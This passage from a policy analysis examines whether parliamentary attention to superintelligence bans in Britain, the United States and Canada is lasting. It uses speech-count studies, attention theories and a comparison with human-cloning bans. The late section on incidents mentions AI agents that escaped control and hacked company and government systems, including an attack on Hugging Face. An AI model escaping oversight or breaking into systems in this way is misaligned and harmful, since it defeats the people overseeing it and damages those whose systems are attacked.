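The researchers first searched in many languages for a broad set of words to do with AI, automation and algorithms. They reasoned that a person or program could remove false matches later but could not recover speeches the search had missed. The search found 19,411 speeches, or 1.3% of the total. The researchers then used a language model to pick out the 5,317 that connected the technology with work, without telling it the speaker's party.

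To check the model, a person independently labeled 538 speeches. The person agreed with 96.9% of the model's "AI and work" labels, and the model found 95.7% of the speeches that the person had labeled that way. On 190 speeches chosen for their difficulty, the model's labels matched a second person's 85.8% of the time.

The share of speeches about AI rose 60%, from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in the first four months of 2026. This is good evidence that AI is taking up more parliamentary time, but the figures come from the broad first search, before the model removed any speeches, so they include some about older kinds of automation. The later step does not correct this because it was designed to find speeches about work.

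Party families raised AI and work at similar rates, but what they said about it varied much more. Chueri and Törnberg also recorded the responses speakers called for. Regulation and restriction, a category that includes bans and moratoriums, made up 21.8% of these responses, compared with 55.2% for investment in AI and support for its use. The largest topic within regulation and restriction was protection for copyright, the creative industries and the media. Even a count of calls to restrict AI would therefore be a very poor measure of attention to superintelligence.

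Their data would also exclude most of the British activity described above. They used only the main debates of lower houses, which leaves out the four Lords exchanges and all committee hearings.

In earlier, simpler work, *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) counted mentions of AI and machine learning in the American, British and Canadian records from 2011 to 2020. In 2020 the number rose in the United States and Britain and fell in Canada. These are raw totals, so the Canadian fall may only mean that members met less often during the pandemic. Suter, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied how speakers described AI, more than how often they mentioned it, in the US Congress, the European Parliament and the parliaments of Singapore and Switzerland from 2014 to 2024.

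### Topic codes and why they hide superintelligence

Researchers can give each speech a topic instead of counting words. The Comparative Agendas Project, an international network of political scientists, has a standard list of 21 main topics, such as health, defence and immigration. Coders choose the main topic of each text, so researchers can compare countries and decades even when the vocabulary changes. A speech on tax relief for mortgages goes under housing, because coders classify by policy area, not by policy instrument.

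In *Supercharging Agenda Setting Research*, Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2026) applied the list to 8 million speeches from 28 European national and regional parliaments, including the British one. They had a large language model code about 35,000 speeches, then used these to train a smaller model to code the rest. When the smaller model was less than 60% confident, they marked the speech as mixed.

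Three people coded the same Croatian speeches by main topic. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement ranged from 0.59 to 0.68 with one another and from 0.60 to 0.64 with the large model. The model was about as reliable as a person, but people often disagreed about what a speech was mainly about.

None of the 21 topics is AI. The nearest is technology, which also covers space exploration, telephones, broadcasting and weather forecasting. The debate of 29 January would probably be split across several topics. Hunt's appeal for a treaty could go under international affairs, Lord Markham's warning about North Korea under defence, and Stevenson's worries about Ofcom under technology. A rise in speeches about superintelligence might not be visible under any of them.

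The codes are still useful for comparison. Economic policy, the running of government and health took up large shares of debate in most of the 28 parliaments, and a researcher could compare the time spent on superintelligence with the time spent on these. To measure debate on superintelligence itself, it would be better to add a new code with a written definition and have two people apply it to the speeches that a word search finds.

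### The Inter-Parliamentary Union's tracker

The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, keeps a list of what parliaments have done about AI, *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), which covered 68 countries by 25 May 2026. The Union's staff update the list monthly with information from the parliaments, recording bills, resolutions, inquiries, reports, working groups and discussions. The list contains short written summaries of these actions but does not count them.

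None of the 68 entries contains the word "superintelligence". AGI appears once, in the American entry, where a commission on relations with China urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build it. About 25 entries mention deepfakes, often because a parliament has passed or is considering a law against them.

This is reasonable evidence that superintelligence was not a major subject for most parliaments by May 2026, but it does not show that nobody had raised it. The British entry covers a Commons debate on sexual deepfakes in January 2026 but omits that month's two Lords debates on advanced AI and the December debate in Westminster Hall. The American entry omits Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, which defines superintelligence. The Canadian entry describes the ethics committee's study of AI but not the exchange about halting development.

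The tracker and the speech counts can also give different impressions of the same country. The Inter-Parliamentary Union reports that Singapore's parliament has had no comprehensive legislative discussion of AI regulation, though members often ask questions about AI. Chueri and Törnberg found that Singapore and Taiwan devoted the largest shares of their speeches to AI and work. Both can be right, because a parliament can talk about AI often without trying to pass a general law on it.

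## How to tell a lasting shift from a burst of attention

Word counts show how much members talk about superintelligence, but not whether they will still be talking about it in two years. Political scientists have three well-known theories of why attention to a subject rises and fades, and what effects remain afterwards.

### Three theories of political attention

Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

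1. A problem exists, but only some experts and interest groups worry about it.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, who expect a quick solution.
3. People realise how much a solution would cost and who would lose by it.
4. Some people get discouraged, others get bored, and a newer problem takes over.
5. The problem gets occasional attention, usually more than it got at the start.

The last stage differs from the first because governments have often set up agencies and programmes in the meantime, and these tend to survive.

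Downs thought that a problem was likely to go through this cycle if most people did not suffer from it directly, if powerful groups benefited from its causes, and if it was not exciting or no longer exciting. Superintelligence has the first two features, since it has not hurt anyone yet, and AI companies and their customers gain from fast development. It is exciting mainly when an AI system does something alarming. On this theory, members' interest should fade as they learn the drawbacks of a ban. Jonathan Reynolds described one such drawback when he warned that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models.

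Superintelligence is a poor fit for Downs's assumption that a problem is usually worse before the public notices it than afterwards. AI systems are becoming more capable, so the danger may grow while people are watching, and new incidents could keep alarming them.

*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the idea on 2,071 changes to American federal organisations between 1933 and 1982, such as the creation, replacement or abolition of an agency. It used these changes rather than budgets, which often rise without any political decision. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Five areas, including defence and welfare, averaged 66% more activity after the peak decade than before it. Housing, which peaked in the 1940s, was an exception, with no more activity afterwards than in the 1930s. A burst of attention therefore usually has a lasting effect,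 and a new public body is good evidence of one.

The second theory comes from Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (2013), first published in 1984. The theory has three "streams": problems that people are paying attention to, policies that somebody has already worked out, and politics, which gives policymakers a motive and an opportunity to act. A major change needs all three at once, in a "window of opportunity". According to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), most of these windows close before anyone can use them. Attention often moves to another problem before people can work out a solution, so it helps to have one ready.

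ControlAI had a draft bill online by May 2026, two months before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Britain therefore has a recognised problem and a proposed policy, but not the political conditions for a ban, because the government opposes one. In the United States the midterm elections helped the ban's supporters, though President Trump can still veto a bill. On Kingdon's theory, a serious accident at the right moment could produce a law quickly. It would probably be the one politicians found easiest to accept, such as a shutdown power.

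In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, Jones and Baumgartner (2010) tried to explain why policy usually changes slowly but sometimes changes a great deal at once, a pattern they call punctuated equilibrium. Governments cannot think about everything, so they leave most subjects to small groups of specialists. Such a group has a "policy monopoly" if it controls who takes part in decisions and can connect its policy with something nobody opposes, such as economic growth. It can lose the monopoly when outsiders start to see the subject differently. They can take the subject to another committee or department without having to convert their opponents.

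Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) use federal crime policy in the 1960s as an example in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*. Press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings all rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. The three measures of attention then stopped moving together. According to the theory, new institutions often stay in place after the public has lost interest.

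British AI policy looks something like a policy monopoly. Ministers in the technology department mostly meet people from the industry and defend their approach with the promise of growth. ControlAI describes superintelligence as a security threat, and its draft bill would move responsibility for it from the technology department to the Home Secretary.

If punctuated equilibrium theory is right, ministers' nearly identical answers between January and September 2026 are weak evidence of what they will do in 2027, since policy can stay the same for years before it changes. But the theory is easier to apply in hindsight than in advance, because it fits both long stability and sudden change. Baumgartner and colleagues also accept that a subject can reach the top of the agenda without any major reform.

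### Five tests and what can be mistaken for them

**Do members outside the original group raise the subject unprompted?** Newcomers usually want change, according to Baumgartner and colleagues, so a new speaker matters more than another speech by a known supporter. But if 20 members ask a campaign's template question, it can look like 20 separate concerns, and signatures can mislead in the same way. Members who have thought about a subject for themselves often relate it to something they already know, as Baroness Harding did when she proposed an inquiry like Mary Warnock's.

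**Do they keep raising it when there is no incident in the news?** Downs would expect them to stop. The date when a member requests a debate is better evidence than the date of the debate itself, because months may pass between the two. If an incident in July prompts an MP to ask for a debate and the House holds it in a quiet November, it will look like lasting interest.

**Do party leaders or committee chairs take up the issue, or does it appear in manifestos?** This is part of Kingdon's politics stream, and leaders can find time for a subject when backbenchers cannot. A promise about AI in general can be mistaken for this sign. Labour's manifesto, for example, promised binding regulation but did not commit the party to prohibit anything.

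**Do members spend scarce resources on it?** They might use a place in the ballot for private members' bills, give it committee time, or vote against their party, which may end an MP's chances of promotion. Introducing a bill in the House of Representatives takes very little effort, though it can look like a similar commitment. Sobel's Ten Minute Rule slot was somewhere in between.

**Do governments change their answers, or assign staff and money?** Peters and Hogwood's findings suggest that such changes are the best sign that attention will have a lasting effect. Observers can easily mistake new wording for a new policy, as when ministers describe a danger more seriously but still refuse to legislate. Money for a related problem can also mislead. Some of the new money in the British Budget is for cyber defences, which a government might fund without any interest in superintelligence.

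### Trying the tests on human cloning

Human reproductive cloning means creating a baby with the same genes as an existing person. Legislators began to take the prospect seriously in 1997, after Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, a clone of an adult animal. They debated a ban before anyone was known to have cloned a human baby. Research cloning uses the same technique to make embryos for medical research, without producing a baby.

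Britain banned reproductive cloning 19 days after its government lost a court case. A regulator had licensed work on human embryos since the 1990s and refused to license reproductive cloning, but on 15 November 2001 the High Court ruled that the law behind the licences did not cover cloned embryos. According to the explanatory notes in the Department of Health's *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* (2001), the government introduced a bill on 21 November, the Lords passed it on the 26th and the Commons on the 29th, and it became law on 4 December. The maximum penalty was ten years in prison.

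On 31 July 2001, the US House of Representatives passed a ban on human cloning by 265 votes to 162, according to Voteview (2001), a database of congressional votes. The Senate never voted on it. The House passed a similar bill on 27 February 2003, by 241 to 155. That bill reached the Senate's calendar, and ProPublica (2003) lists no further action on it.

| Test | Britain, before the ruling | United States, 2001–03 |
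|---|---|---|
| Outside members raise it unprompted | Met: peers from several parties pressed ministers | Met: members of both parties sponsored bills |
| Interest without an incident | Partly met: official inquiries since 1997, but peers also cited an Italian doctor's plans | Partly met: hearings over many months, but interest rose after announcements |
| Leaders take it up | Met: the government promised a ban in August 2000 | Met: President Bush supported the House bill |
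| Scarce resources | Partly met: debates and a committee report, but no time for a bill | Met: hearings, a committee vote and two House votes |
| Government answers, staff and money | Met: a regulator already refused licences | Partly met: a presidential council recommended a ban, but no agency had clear powers |

The two countries score about the same on the tests, but only one passed a law. The tests correctly predicted that attention would last, since Congress was still voting on cloning in 2003, but they could not predict whether it would lead to legislation.

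Two other signs did better. One was the British government's **repeated promise to legislate**. On 4 July 2001, four months before the ruling, Lord Alton asked when ministers would act, and the junior health minister, Lord Hunt, said they would do so as soon as parliamentary time allowed (Hansard, 2001). Alton later chaired the inquiry into AI and human rights, and Hunt asked for a moratorium on superintelligence in 2026. The promise could easily have seemed empty, because the government had just left the ban out of its legislative programme.

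The better sign was whether supporters could **separate the ban from a more divisive question**, which in both countries was research cloning. In Britain, Parliament had already settled that question. UK Parliament's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Research Purposes) Regulations 2000* (2001) records that on 22 January 2001 peers voted 212 to 92 against delaying new rules on embryo research. Ministers could then offer a bill that dealt only with reproductive cloning. According to Hansard's *Human Reproductive Cloning Bill*, MPs voted 288 to 49 against a hostile amendment that the minister said would reopen the argument about research.

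American legislators never managed to separate reproductive cloning from research cloning. In its *Legislative Updates*, the National Institutes of Health counted 12 cloning bills in the Congress of 2001–02. Seven would have banned only reproductive cloning, and five would have banned research cloning too. Talks on a Senate debate collapsed in June 2002 because the two sides could not agree whether to allow amendments. In 2003 the House rejected a ban on reproductive cloning alone, by 231 votes to 174, and passed the broader ban.

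The Center for Genetics and Society's *Failure to Pass Federal Cloning legislation, 1997-2003* describes how a broad cloning ban failed in the Senate in 1998, when only 42 senators, all Republicans who opposed abortion, voted to end debate. Biotechnology companies officially supported a narrower ban but made no effort to get it passed. Senator Edward Kennedy told colleagues that there was "absolutely no need to act tomorrow", because nobody could yet clone a person. By 2001 few people still argued this, but agreeing that the danger was real did not settle the dispute over research.

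This suggests a sixth test for superintelligence: do supporters agree on what to ban, and can they separate it from a more divisive question?

Cloning was also easier to legislate on in other ways. Hardly anyone wanted to clone a person, whereas several large companies want to build superintelligence. Britain banned a single physical act, placing in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilisation. The drafters therefore did not need to define cloning, while the superintelligence bills need long definitions and lists of precursors.

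The British law also shows the disadvantages of acting quickly. Baroness Knight complained that it did not cover placing cloned embryos in animals or artificial wombs, according to Hansard (2001). The Commons passed the bill without discussing any detailed amendments. The ban still lasted, and Parliament repealed the 2001 Act in 2009 only because a wider law on human embryos had replaced it.

### Scores for Britain, the United States and Canada

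The scores below cover events up to early December 2026. "Unknown" means that the evidence found was too thin to judge.

| Test | Britain | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside members raise it unprompted | Partly met: many peers spoke, but ControlAI had helped several | Met: members of both parties raised it in 2025 | Partly met: Luc Thériault pressed a witness about stopping development |
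| Interest without an incident | Partly met: four Lords exchanges in early 2026, then little until September | Partly met: Hawley's bill came before the July breach, but many others followed it | Unknown: a hearing in January and a statement in June, but nothing found since |
| Leaders, chairs or manifestos take it up | Partly met: Burnham wants humans to keep control, but no party is known to want a ban | Partly met: Casar leads the House progressives, but neither party supports a ban | Partly met: the Bloc's MPs joined a call for a treaty |
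| Scarce resources | Partly met: a committee recommendation and a Ten Minute Rule slot | Not met: no hearing or vote found on a ban | Not met: part of one hearing, and no bill found |
| Government answers, staff and money | Partly met: a new Cabinet committee and money for testing | Partly met: officials forced two models offline, but Trump opposes "robust regulation" | Unknown: no reply to the call for a treaty found |
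| Supporters agree on a separate ban | Partly met: more than 70 members back one bill, but no official text was found | Not met: the ban comes with a pause and a new department | Partly met: signatories want the same treaty, but have no bill |

The only clear "met" in the table is for the United States on the first test. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked about losing control of superintelligence in June 2025, apparently before ControlAI began briefing Congress. Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, proposed his testing bill that September. Someone else may have briefed them, but one campaign is unlikely to explain the interest of both.

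The United States could reasonably score "not met" on government action. The Commerce Department took Anthropic's models offline under a trade law, and that decision may have had little to do with superintelligence. Britain's score is easier to defend because the prime minister will chair a Cabinet committee that brings several departments together. But the committee covers AI in general and could spend most of its time on economic growth.

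The Sanders–Casar bill repeats the main mistake of the American cloning bills. It combines a ban on superintelligence with a pause on all advanced AI, so a senator who supports only the ban cannot vote for it separately. Casar's proposed "skinny bill" on self-improving AI would partly solve this.

Canada's scores rest on very little evidence. The Inter-Parliamentary Union reports that the ethics committee also heard from the AI minister and officials in February 2026, and that MPs asked about the national strategy and future regulation. Its account does not mention superintelligence, though members may have raised it. Canada also has a cross-party parliamentary group on emerging technology that connects legislators with experts. Such a group could keep legislators discussing superintelligence between incidents, but there may have been no such discussion there so far.

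### Incidents as a rival explanation

Another explanation for the rise in attention is that AI agents did alarming things in 2026 and legislators reacted, as they do after a train crash. On this view the campaign made little difference, and interest will fall if the incidents stop.

The timing partly supports this. In announcing the proposed American ban, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office listed among recent events that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had acknowledged that their AI had escaped control and hacked into other companies' systems, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach it disclosed in July. Lieu and Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act shortly after that disclosure, and British ministers changed how they described the danger only after the summer. According to Axios, Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.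 He did so in September, so it is too early to tell how long the demand will last in Congress.

But the July breach cannot explain how the interest began. Hawley and Blumenthal had put a definition of superintelligence into a bill ten months earlier. The four Lords exchanges took place in January and February, and the Canadian statement came out in June. Searches found no similar rise in the Canadian parliament after the breach, although it was as public in Canada as in the United States. This is weak evidence, because Canadian MPs were on their summer break and the later record is sparse.

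The incidents seem to have had more influence on what legislators proposed. Most of the American bills that followed the breach would use shutdown powers, tests or reports to deal with existing systems that misbehave. Someone who had only heard about the Hugging Face attack would have good reason to want an off switch, but less reason to want a permanent ban on superintelligence, which does not exist yet.

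In the case of cloning, an incident revived an existing campaign. On 27 December 2002 Clonaid, a company with links to a religious movement, announced the birth of the first cloned baby. The claim met with a lot of scepticism, but *Cloning*, an official summary of bills in the next Congress, says it prompted several members to introduce bills soon afterwards. Two months after the announcement, the House passed one sponsored by Dave Weldon, who had got a similar bill through the House in 2001, but the Senate still did not act.

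One way to separate the two explanations is to measure how far attention falls after an incident. Suppose members mention superintelligence five times a month before an incident, 40 times in the month after it, and 12 times a month half a year later. Of the 35 extra mentions, 28 have gone, so most of the rise was a burst. But the normal level has more than doubled, the kind of lasting effect that Peters and Hogwood found. If the incident had been the only cause, mentions would probably have returned to about five.

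This comparison requires a few months without incidents, and there has been no such period since July. Reports of AI agents breaking into government systems followed in the autumn, and Burnham told MPs that AI-assisted attacks had risen sharply in November. Until the incidents stop for that long, nobody can tell how much of the attention would remain. If they continue, legislators will probably keep returning to the subject, whether or not campaigners first brought it to them.
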